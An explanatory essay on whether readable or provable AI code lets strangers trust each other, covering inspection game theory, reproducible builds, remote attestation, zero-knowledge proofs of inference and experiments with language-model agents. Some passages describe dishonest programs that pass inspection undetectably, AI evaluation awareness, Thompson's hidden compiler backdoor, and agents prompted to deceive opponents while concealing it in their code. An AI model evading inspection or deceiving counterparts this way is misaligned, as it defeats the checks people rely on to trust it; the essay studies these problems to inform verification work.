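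Bobble earns 25 at any inspection cost between 0 and 20, so within that range better inspection tools would benefit only Alice. Bobble therefore has a reason to make its AI readable enough for Alice to consider a deal, but no reason to make it any more readable.

Alice could also do better by committing to a fixed inspection rate. If Bobble knew that an auditor would inspect slightly more than five in six AIs regardless, it would never steal, and she would gain about 19.2 after paying for the audits.

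### When inspection does harm

Kovařík and colleagues proved that inspection at a low enough cost can make both sides better off whenever distrust of the inspected party is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games, it can hurt either side or both.

The inspected player is worse off when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. Suppose each player picks a number, and the second pays the first if the numbers match but collects from the first if they don't. The second player relies on being unpredictable, so inspecting its code can only help the first.

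Inspection can even hurt the inspector. In one example, the second player chooses left or right, and left is better for that player whatever the first player does. Without inspection, the first player expects left, and the outcome is worth 2 to the first player and 1 to the second. If the first player always inspects, however, the second can commit to right, knowing that the first will see this and adapt. The first player then gets 1 and the second gets 2.

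Inspection hurts both sides if their cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two partners can each earn 100 from a joint business, after which the second puts the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The first partner won't try to guess the password, because a wrong guess leads to jail. But if the first partner can easily simulate the second's choice of password, the first can steal the money. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the business.

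In some games, the best inspection cost is above zero but not prohibitive. Kovařík and colleagues combined the password game with an unfair guessing game, in which the first player would almost certainly lose 150, and let the second player choose between them. Without inspection, the first player refuses to play because the second would choose the unfair game. With free inspection, the second player refuses because the first would steal the password. At a cost of 101, it is worthwhile for the first player to inspect to avoid the unfair game, but not to steal the extra 100. The players then mostly cooperate and earn nearly 100 and 75.

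### AIs that act at random

If an AI relies on a source of randomness that nobody can predict, an inspector who reads its code perfectly still learns only the probabilities of what it will do. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) proved in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that this kind of inspection doesn't help in a simple trust game. The payoffs in their game differ slightly from Alice's, but the argument also applies to her.

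Suppose Bobble is about to submit an AI that always cooperates. It could instead submit one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still accept it after an inspection because she would still expect a profit. Bobble can lower the rate further. At 85.6%, Alice's expected profit from trusting just covers the inspection cost of 7. Even below that rate, she will accept any AI that cooperates more than 80% of the time, because she has already paid the programmer and can't get the money back. Bobble therefore prefers an AI that cooperates 80% of the time to a fully honest one, whether or not Alice inspects.

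At 80%, however, Alice expects to gain nothing from trusting Bobble, so an inspection is never worth its cost. She stops inspecting and walks away, as in the original game. Kovařík and colleagues extended this negative result to any game in which the inspected player sees the other's move before acting, as Bobble does when Alice hands over her savings.

The argument assumes that Alice accepts every deal worth accepting. It would not apply to a program that required five clean test runs in a row, because that program would sometimes reject an AI that Alice could expect to profit from. But she would have to commit to that rule in advance and stick to it.

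Inspection can also become useful again if Alice can adjust how much she trusts Bob's robot. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, if Alice trusts the robot fully, each side gets 20 when it cooperates, but a theft moves 100 from her to Bob. She can instead keep the money in a jurisdiction with higher taxes but safer banks, where each side gets only 10 from cooperation but a theft moves only 25. The robot can't tell which option she has chosen.

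When inspection is costly, Bob can no longer make the robot so dishonest that Alice is on the verge of leaving. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she switches to the safer banks and Bob loses much of his profit. At 88%, she still expects to gain about 6 from either option, which is enough to make inspection worthwhile. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly submits the 88% robot but occasionally submits one that always steals. Alice sometimes inspects and otherwise uses the safer banks. If an inspection costs 2, she gains about 3.4 on average and Bob gains about 17.

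The safer banks work because they halve Alice's possible gain but cut her possible loss by three quarters. Handing over half the money would not work, because it would halve both, and Alice would accept a robot exactly when she would trust it fully. The result also requires full trust to be profitable enough that Bob wants to earn it.

Learning less can be an advantage. If an inspection reveals only the probability of each action, a randomly generated password stays secret, and the two business partners can cooperate again. Kovařík and colleagues constructed a game in which inspection benefits both sides if it reveals only these probabilities, but not if it reveals exact actions.

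### Inspections that miss a thief

Inspectors also make mistakes. The following calculation extends the model of Kovařík and colleagues, who assumed that inspections are always accurate. Let the miss rate *e* be the chance that an inspection passes an AI that will in fact steal. Suppose Alice inspects every AI, trusts those that pass, and has no other way to deter theft. A dishonest AI then earns Bobble 150*e* on average, while an honest one earns 25. Bobble stays honest only if

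150*e* ≤ 25, or *e* ≤ 1/6.

If Alice can choose whether to pay for each inspection, a small miss rate reduces her gain only slightly. When an inspection costs *c* and the miss rate is *e*, she has to inspect a fraction (5/6)/(1 − *e*) of AIs to keep Bobble indifferent between honesty and stealing, and Bobble is dishonest with probability *c*/(100(1 − *e*)). With a cost of 7 and a miss rate of 10%, Alice inspects 93% of the time and gains 15.3 on average, about 1 less than with perfect inspections. At a miss rate of 16%, she still gains 14.6. If the miss rate is above one sixth, Bobble would do better by stealing even if she inspected every time, so she walks away and gains nothing.

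False alarms make the condition stricter. If inspections reject a fraction *f* of honest AIs, Bobble earns only 25(1 − *f*) by being honest, and the highest tolerable miss rate falls to (1 − *f*)/6, which is 15% when *f* is 10%.

A second inspection would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Two inspections that each miss 30% of thieves would together miss 9%, which is low enough to deter Bobble if Alice always used both. In practice, a trick that fools one inspector will often fool another.

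The relevant miss rate is also hard to measure. An inspector might catch 95% of the dishonest programs in a test collection, but Bobble can search beyond that collection for the dishonest program most likely to pass. The chance of missing that program may be far higher than 5%.

### Programs that look the same

At worst, Bobble can find a dishonest program that looks exactly like an honest one to Alice. Duclaux and colleagues studied this problem in a theory of partial transparency. In their version of a program game, a program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. The list depends on the opponent's actual program, but different programs can produce the same list.

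A player has undetectable deviations if they can always switch to a program that takes any action they like without changing what their opponent observes, whatever program they have submitted and whatever they learn about the opponent. The researchers proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the possible outcomes when players can read programs are exactly those of the original game. This holds for equilibria in which neither player picks a program at random.

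To see why, suppose Alice's program trusts Bobble's AI in equilibrium and the AI cooperates. Bobble can replace it with an AI that looks the same but steals. Alice's program responds only to what it can observe, which hasn't changed, so it still hands over the savings. Bobble gains an extra 125, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. Only Bobble needs to be able to deviate undetectably for this argument to work. A separate version of the theorem covers that case and implies that Alice walks away.

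She doesn't have to see the whole program. A signal with only two possible values would be enough if it always distinguished AIs that would rob her from those that wouldn't. But even a million pages of code would be useless if they left out the part that handles withdrawals.

Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, in which Alice sees only how the AI behaves in a set of tests. Bobble can change what the AI does in every other situation without affecting the test results. This is why evaluation awareness, in which an AI recognizes that it may be in a test, is a concern.

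### How much transparency is enough?

Most signals fall between revealing nothing and revealing everything. To study this range, Duclaux and colleagues returned to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the eight programs from their population experiment. They measured transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's program that a signal removes. At 0, the signal is useless, and at 1, it identifies the program. At 0.48, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as if three programs were equally likely.

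Each program works out what it would do against every program on its list. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least a threshold the researchers call its caution. Signals made programs harder to tell apart if they behaved alike in one set of trials, and if they had similar code in another.

For the signals based on behaviour, the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium was:

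| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency needed | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |

When caution is 0.8 and transparency is 0.47, both players defect in every equilibrium. At a transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Signals based on code produce a similar pattern, although at a caution of 0.5, cooperation requires a transparency of only 0.07. Programs that require certainty need full transparency to cooperate with either kind of signal.

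These thresholds are sharp partly because of the design. There are only eight programs, and each switches completely from defection to cooperation when a probability reaches its caution level, so a tiny change in the signal can change the whole outcome. The single threshold at each caution level also depends on the earlier assumption about DupocBot's two unsolved pairs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

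Partial transparency has risks even above the threshold. Even DupocBot can be exploited when it sees only a partial signal, because it may cooperate with an opponent that merely resembles programs that would cooperate. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. The 0.48 figure doesn't apply directly to Alice, who plays a different game, although she too needs to be 80% sure of cooperation.

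### Cooperating with similar programs

A single number can be enough to support cooperation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that learn only one number, which measures how different they are from each other. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

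Suppose each program cooperates if the measured difference is at most its threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate and each gets a payoff of 3.

Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The measured difference becomes 0.1 plus the noise, so this player cooperates 80% of the time. But the other player also sees a larger difference and cooperates only 90% of the time. The first player gains 0.2 from the extra defections but loses 0.3 from the other's reduced cooperation, leaving an average of 2.9. Neither player gains by lowering the threshold, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

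In this example, no player can deviate without being detected, because any change in how much a program cooperates also changes the measured difference. The measure therefore has to depend on the features that determine the program's action. Counting changed lines of code would be a poor measure, because a thief might need to change only one line.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure, similarity can support the same wide range of outcomes as full transparency. But similarity can also make choosing among them easier. In symmetric games like this one, if the measure satisfies some natural conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. This helps Alice and Bobble less, because they have different roles and options.

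The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. In 26 of these, the networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.8. The pretrained networks cooperated almost fully at first but partly unlearned this when trained against each other.

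### What a record leaves open

A reputation is another kind of partial view of a program. Suppose that Bobble's AI has managed 1,000 accounts of up to $10,000 without stealing anything, and Alice now offers it $100,000. An honest AI would have this record, but so would one that steals only from accounts above $50,000. If Alice treats the record purely as evidence about the program, she can't be certain how the AI will behave with an account of her size. Bobble can switch from the honest program to the dishonest one without changing the record she sees. The theorem about undetectable deviations therefore applies, and a longer record of small accounts wouldn't help.

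The record may still be evidence that Bobble will be honest. If most firms use the same program for accounts of every size and don't tailor it to deceive large customers, 1,000 honest dealings are good evidence about the next one. But this depends on what Alice knows about other firms, and Bobble has the most to gain from being an exception when the account is large.

The threat of losing customers doesn't require Alice to predict what the program will do from its past behaviour. She can't detect the change in Bobble's program before she hands over her savings, but later customers may learn of the theft. But the earlier requirement of five further dealings assumed they were all the same size. If Bobble's other customers each bring in only a tenth as much profit, Bobble must expect 50 further dealings, even if every theft comes to light.

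## How can a stranger prove which code it is running?

The theory so far assumes that the program Alice inspects is the one that will handle her money. Suppose Bobble sends her honest source code, the text that programmers write. That text goes through several steps before it moves any money, and somebody could swap in something else at any step.

| Step | What normally happens | What somebody could swap |
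|---|---|---|
| Source code to program | A compiler translates the text into machine instructions | Bobble compiles a different text, or the compiler adds instructions |
| Program to server | Bobble copies the program to a server | Bobble copies another program, or an old version with a known flaw |
| Server to running process | The server loads the program, its settings and the AI's weights | Bobble loads a different model or adds new orders from head office |
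| Process to action | The AI tells the bank what to do | Bobble logs in to the account and gives the bank its own instructions |

An honest AI doesn't protect Alice if Bobble also has the password to her account.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

The compiler is easy to overlook. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how he had used a compiler to plant a flaw in the Unix program that checks passwords, without leaving a trace in any source code.

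1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the password program, it added a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
2. A compiler is itself a program that somebody has to compile. He therefore added a second rule, which made the compiler insert both rules whenever it compiled a new version of itself.
3. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result and put the original source back.

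After that, every compiler built from the clean source still contained both rules. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" and added that similar flaws in a computer's hardware would be even harder to find.

David Wheeler's 2009 doctoral thesis sets out a partial defence. The tester compiles the compiler's clean source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler had not been tampered with, the final product should match it bit for bit. The test misses tampering only if the unrelated compiler contains the same trick, so an attacker would have to corrupt both.

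### Reproducible builds

Alice could compile Bobble's source code herself and compare the result with the program that Bobble distributes. But compiling the same code twice often produces different programs, even without tampering, according to *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway* in the security newsletter Educated Guesswork. Programs may include the time of compilation, and different versions of a compiler produce different output. When engineers at Mozilla changed only the layout of some Firefox code, the compiled program changed too, because a few error messages contained line numbers.

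A reproducible build removes these differences, so that the same source always gives the same program. Alice can then rely on other people's checks:

1. Bobble publishes its source code and exact instructions for compiling it.
2. Independent reviewers compile it and calculate a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
3. Bobble enters the hash of each version it releases in a public log.
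4. Alice calculates the hash of her own copy and looks for it in the log.

The log, which engineers call binary transparency, makes it harder for Bobble to give Alice a dishonest copy while everyone else gets an honest one. Together, these steps show that her copy came from the published source. She still has to trust the compiler, and somebody has to do the checking. Educated Guesswork expects a mismatch in Chrome to attract far more attention than one in a package with 20 users. As of December 2024, neither Chrome nor Firefox had reproducible builds, though the Tor Browser, a privacy browser based on Firefox, did.

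All this helps if Alice runs the program on her own computer, but Bobble runs its AI on its own servers, so she has no copy to check.

### Smart contracts

A blockchain runs its smart contracts publicly. When somebody uses a contract on Ethereum, one machine proposes the result, and thousands of others run the same code on the same input and reject the result if theirs differs. Alice can compile the published source and check that it matches the compiled code at the contract's address. Bobble would have to corrupt a large part of the network to run different code without her noticing.

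She still has to trust that the machines' operators won't agree to change the rules. She should also check that the contract can't be changed. Many contracts pass each request to a second contract, which the owner can replace. This lets the owner fix bugs, but it would also let Bobble switch to dishonest code after she had inspected the honest version.

Running every step of a large language model on thousands of machines is far too expensive, but a contract can still limit what the model does with Alice's money. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes blockchain accounts that give an agent limited powers that the owner can withdraw. Such an account could let Bobble's AI trade certain assets but send money only to Alice. Bobble could no longer empty the account with an order of its own. It might still have the AI buy worthless assets from Bobble at a high price, so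 the contract would have to limit prices as well.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it.
3. Alice sends the server a random number that she has never used before.
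4. The chip signs the hashes together with her number, which shows that the statement is new.
5. Alice checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate. She then compares the hashes with those of the program she inspected, which she can get from a reproducible build.

This works for programs of any size and slows them down much less than running them on a blockchain. Companies already use it for AI. Tinfoil (2026), which sells access to language models, presents it as a way to tell whether a provider is serving the model it advertises or a silently compressed version. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025 instead has a separate server check the machine and release the secret keys only if it has loaded the right software.

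Attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but it cannot rule out that someone later took over the program through a bug. Alice also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the server. noze points out that Nvidia's white paper on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the guarantee.

Research published in 2025 suggests that this exclusion matters. Several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD chips with fairly cheap equipment. In some cases they obtained the secret keys used for attestation. Someone with such a key can sign false statements, including ones about software the chip never loaded, until the manufacturer cancels the key.

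Attestation is therefore fairly good evidence if a cloud company that Alice trusts owns the server and Bobble only rents it. It is much weaker if the server is in Bobble's own building, because Bobble is the party she is worried about. With $125,000 to gain from a single theft, Bobble could easily afford the equipment.

Governments that want to check each other's AI data centres have the same problem on a larger scale, since each side may distrust the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable to hash all data going in or out. An auditor could later demand the data that produced any hash and check it at a separate facility.

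### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let Alice rely on mathematics instead of a chip. Bobble would prove to her that a particular program produced a particular output without revealing anything else about the program.

This is practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Suppose Bobble says that the answer is C. Alice can pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and compare A(B*r*) with C*r*, which takes only three million. If C is right, the two always agree. If C has even one wrong entry, and she does the arithmetic modulo a prime number of about two billion, they agree with a chance of at most one in two billion. (Arithmetic modulo a prime keeps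 only the remainder after dividing by it.)

Proof systems use random checks of this general kind for the whole model:

1. Bobble publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a fingerprint that it can't later match with different weights.
2. It runs the model, records the intermediate results and commits to that record too.
3. It derives random challenges by hashing the commitments, so it can't know the challenges before it has fixed the record.
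4. It answers the challenges. Unless the record follows the model's arithmetic, its answers will almost certainly be inconsistent.
5. Alice checks the answers against the commitments. Bobble has masked them with random numbers, so they reveal nothing about the weights.

If only remainders are checked, Bobble could cheat by replacing a number with one that differs by a multiple of the prime. Both numbers have the same remainder, just as 3 and 15 look the same on a 12-hour clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by also proving limits on the size of the numbers.

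### What proofs cost now

The first systems worked only for small models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces progress from an image classifier with 15 million parameters, or weights, to language models with billions. The largest model in the table is Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. The figures for Maverick come from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

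| Proof system | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | VGG-16 (images) | 15 million | 88 seconds |
| zkLLM | A language model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
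| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches |

The tests used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. The last two systems date from November 2026, and each needs only one graphics processor. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with outside researchers, uses roughly 70 to 95 times the processor time of ordinary use. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

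This would be a huge increase in cost for a chatbot, but it is negligible for Alice. If Bobble's AI made 1,000 decisions a year about her savings, Sable's proofs would cost about $64, compared with the $25,000 she expects to gain. She would still have to pay a programmer $7,000, as in the earlier example, because the proofs show only that the model giving the orders is the one the programmer tested, not whether it is honest.

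The model's owner can also prove the results of a test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* describes proofs that a model with secret weights reached a stated score on public data. Bobble could prove that its AI passed Alice's tests, then prove that the same weights produced every later order.

### What the proofs leave out

Proofs need exact arithmetic, but AI companies normally run models with rounded decimals. The rounding depends on the order of the calculations, so the same model can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which behaves a little differently. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*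 reports that none of 192 replies produced with the usual arithmetic matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. So Bobble would have to run the provable version for Alice, and she would have to test that version.

Alice also has to check what a proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request. It can check the whole reply, but to a looser standard, and Solberg notes that it can't detect a reply that Bobble has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices made in generating it. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public.

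The proof software that runs can also differ from what people examined. Anthropic's team used Lean, the proof-checking language, to verify FlashProve's protocol and a slow program that checks proofs. The team didn't verify the fast checker this way, although it agreed with the slow one on every test. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code all match.

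Checking only a sample of the computation takes less work than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small part of it, including some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests proofs of sampled layers on models of up to 70 billion parameters, although the largest test was run only once.

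Checking a random sample of layers will easily catch a provider that has swapped the whole model, because every layer will be wrong, but it is less likely to catch a small change. If Bobble alters one layer out of 80 and Alice checks eight, she has a 10% chance of noticing. At those odds, the threat of lost business keeps Bobble honest only if it expects at least 50 further dealings.

### Public code and the DAO

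Alice can have perfect proof of which code is running and still not know what it will do. In 2016, thousands of people put about $150 million into the DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts on Ethereum. The code was public, and under the fund's terms it overrode any description in ordinary language.

When investors withdrew their share, the contract sent the money before reducing their balance. If the investor was itself a smart contract, the payment triggered that contract's code, which could immediately make another withdrawal. An investor with a balance of $10 could therefore withdraw $10 repeatedly while the balance still showed $10.

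Programmers had discussed this kind of bug in public earlier that month. On 12 June, one of the DAO's creators assured investors that the bug put none of their money at risk. On 17 June, an attacker used it to take 3.6 million ether, the currency of Ethereum, then worth more than $50 million. Every machine on the network ran the published program correctly during the theft.

The DAO's rules stopped the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. In July, most of Ethereum's operators adopted new software that moved the money to a contract where investors could claim refunds. A minority refused and kept the old version of the blockchain going as Ethereum Classic. The operators' ability to override a contract helped the investors, but it also means that a contract's code is final only if the operators choose not to override it.

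The DAO was a small program. Firefox, according to Educated Guesswork, has tens of millions of lines of code, and reading one line per second without a break would take about a year. Firefox's developers review practically every line before adding it and still miss bugs, even though authors and reviewers are on the same side. A dishonest author can hide a flaw on purpose. The Underhanded C Contest used to give prizes for programs that looked harmless but misbehaved on certain inputs.

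Instead of planting a flaw, Bobble could find an accidental one, leave it in place and use it later. Alice would have no proof that Bobble had known about it. Reviews are getting cheaper, though. Shen and colleagues find that AI agents have made continuous security checks of smart contracts affordable. Bobble can use the same tools to look for flaws, so it also matters who finds them first.

### Claims about goods, money and events

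Some claims can't be verified by inspecting code. If Bobble says it has $200,000 in reserve to compensate clients, Alice can't confirm this by examining its AI. The same is true of a supplier's claim that a part is made of steel or that a shipment left on Tuesday. *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025), from the British government research agency ARIA, points out that the encryption and digital signatures behind online trade do not extend to the physical world.

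A smart contract can hold a buyer's payment until a delivery arrives, but someone has to report the delivery. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, calls this the oracle problem, in which a signal is only as trustworthy as whoever measures the facts behind it. His solution is to publish the data so that anyone can redo the calculation. This lets people check totals and averages, such as a factory's total electricity use, but not whether the original meter readings were correct, because nobody can go back and take them again.

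The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which launched in November 2026 with £2.4 million from ARIA, is working on this problem. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer whose AI agent is looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent says its firm meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable. The two firms have never dealt with each other, and the records behind these claims are confidential. Human auditors could check them, but CCTI considers that too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

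CCTI plans to combine two tools. The first ties each piece of data to its source, for instance with a digital signature. The second is a proof that the signed data supports a claim, without revealing the data. In the supplier's case, this might work as follows:

1. An electricity meter signs its readings, and a bank signs a statement of the supplier's balance.
2. The supplier's agent calculates the emissions per component from the signed readings.
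3. It proves that the signatures are valid, that the calculation is correct and that the result is below 2 kilograms.
4. The manufacturer's agent checks the proof and learns only that the claim is true of the signed data.

Other researchers have tried this approach for particular industries. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) applies it to carbon footprints, and *OreProof* (2026) to the origin of critical minerals.

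The manufacturer must still trust the bank, the meter and whoever installed the meter. It also needs to know that the supplier has left nothing out. If the supplier makes half its components in a second building without a meter, every signature will be valid but the carbon footprint will be wrong. Its bank balance might be borrowed money that it repays the next day. Somebody therefore still has to visit the factory, though proofs can reduce the auditor's job to checking the meters and the list of buildings.

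CCTI hypothesises that agents with such proofs will reach agreements that humans, or agents without them, would not. The centre is a few weeks old, so there is little evidence either way.

### Why not publish everything?

If Bobble published its AI's weights, Alice could run the model herself and would need no proof of what it had computed. *zkComposer* (2026) explains that proofs are useful because providers want to keep the weights secret. The supplier has similar reasons to keep its full records secret, since they would show competitors how it makes the component and show the manufacturer the lowest price the supplier could afford to accept. Publication can also help thieves, as it did in the theft from the DAO's investors.

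Proving selected properties avoids much of this, but the parties have to choose the right ones. *Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (2026) notes that escrow systems for digital goods can confirm that a buyer has paid and received the right file, but not that a hidden design is printable. The buyer needs to know whether the design works, and proof that the file is the right one doesn't show that. A supplier that chooses the properties will choose those that make it look good.

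Secrets can also leak through the questions. Each proof that a figure is above or below some level reveals a little about it, and 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one number among a million. Refusing to answer also reveals something. Economists have known since the early 1980s that if firms can easily prove their figures, those with good ones will do so, and buyers will assume the worst about any firm that doesn't. Firms with average figures then have to prove theirs too, followed by firms with progressively worse figures. The supplier may therefore keep its exact figures secret, but once its competitors offer proofs, it can hardly avoid offering some too.

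## What do language-model agents do with a reputation or with readable code?

In theory, either a record or readable code can keep a stranger honest, but only if the players understand the evidence and respond to it sensibly. If Alice and Bobble leave their dealings to language models, the models have to do this for them. Researchers have used games played for points to test whether models can do it, usually prompting each model to maximise its own score.

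### Predicting what a program will do

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins with a code-reading test called SPARC. The test uses 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library, averaging 76 lines each. A model reads one program and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to find the right answer.

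A program's name can reveal its strategy, so the researchers made a second version without comments or meaningful class names (the labels of a program's main building blocks) and a third in which nearly every name was a random string.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
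| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

OpenAI's o4-mini did best. Scrambling the names lowered its score by only a few points, so it must have relied mostly on the program's logic. Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference than the names did. Without it, Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss. Models made more mistakes about programs that act at random than about other programs.

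These scores are close to the limit of what Alice could use. The accuracy figures combine missed defectors with false alarms. If o4-mini made both kinds of error equally often, it would miss 12% of dishonest programs with class names hidden, which is below the 14.7% at which Bobble would start to profit from theft even if Alice inspected every program. With all names scrambled, the miss rate would be 15.8% and the limit 14.0%, so Bobble could profit from theft just by renaming its variables. Bobble would also write its program to fool a reader, whereas nobody wrote the SPARC programs that way.

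All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much better programmers and would probably score higher.

### Agents that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents play against each other by writing programs. All the agents ran on Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In each of ten stages, both agents submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing the next program, each agent could read its opponent's last one and the history of play. Each program also received the other's current code when it ran, as in the theory of program equilibrium.

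One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0. The other game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player earns one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

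The prompts gave agents one of three objectives:

- *Payoff maximisers* had to get the highest score they could.
- *Cooperative agents* had to do the same while cooperating whenever possible and never deceiving the opponent. They could defend themselves.
- *Deceptive agents* could mislead the opponent whenever it helped. The prompt reminded them that the opponent would read their code, and told them not to reveal any deception there.

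In GPT-4o's evaluations, the deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints (code meant mainly to mislead) with any frequency. One of their programs listed its own possible moves in the Coin Game, simulated a greedy opponent's reply to each, and chose the best move.

But the deceptive agents did not score substantially more than their opponents in either game. Agents of every kind generally did best against cooperative ones, which lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types.

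The researchers used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. Readable code therefore did not drive out agents instructed to deceive. But "cooperative" and "deceptive" describe the agents' prompts, and an agent with permission to deceive may still find that cooperating scores best.

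The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage, when there was no history, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents dropped the code-reading parts and wrote simpler programs that responded to the opponent's past moves. Most were variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The agents themselves could still read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the judge found that all but 9.9% of the later programs showed some reaction to it. The code therefore still influenced what the agents wrote, but the programs relied mainly on past moves once they were running. If Alice deals with Bobble only once, she would have no such history of her own.

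### Strategies written in plain English

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested how newer models read strategies written as short documents in ordinary language instead of as programs. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of the nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

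Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions. When Glass repeated the exercise with two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements were all over borderline cases, such as whether a strategy that shares with everyone it considers cooperative is too generous to exploiters. These results are a big improvement on a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. According to Glass, those programs analysed each other so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored the code and played randomly.

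Agreement is weaker evidence than SPARC's accuracy scores, because nobody can run a document to see what it does. One case has no single right answer. The strategy called Mirror shares if the other player would share with it, so when two Mirrors meet, "both share" and "both take" each fit the text. The model chose sharing. The two Mirrors therefore cooperate because the model interpreting them happens to favour cooperation, not because of a proof like the one Löb's theorem guarantees for two FairBots.

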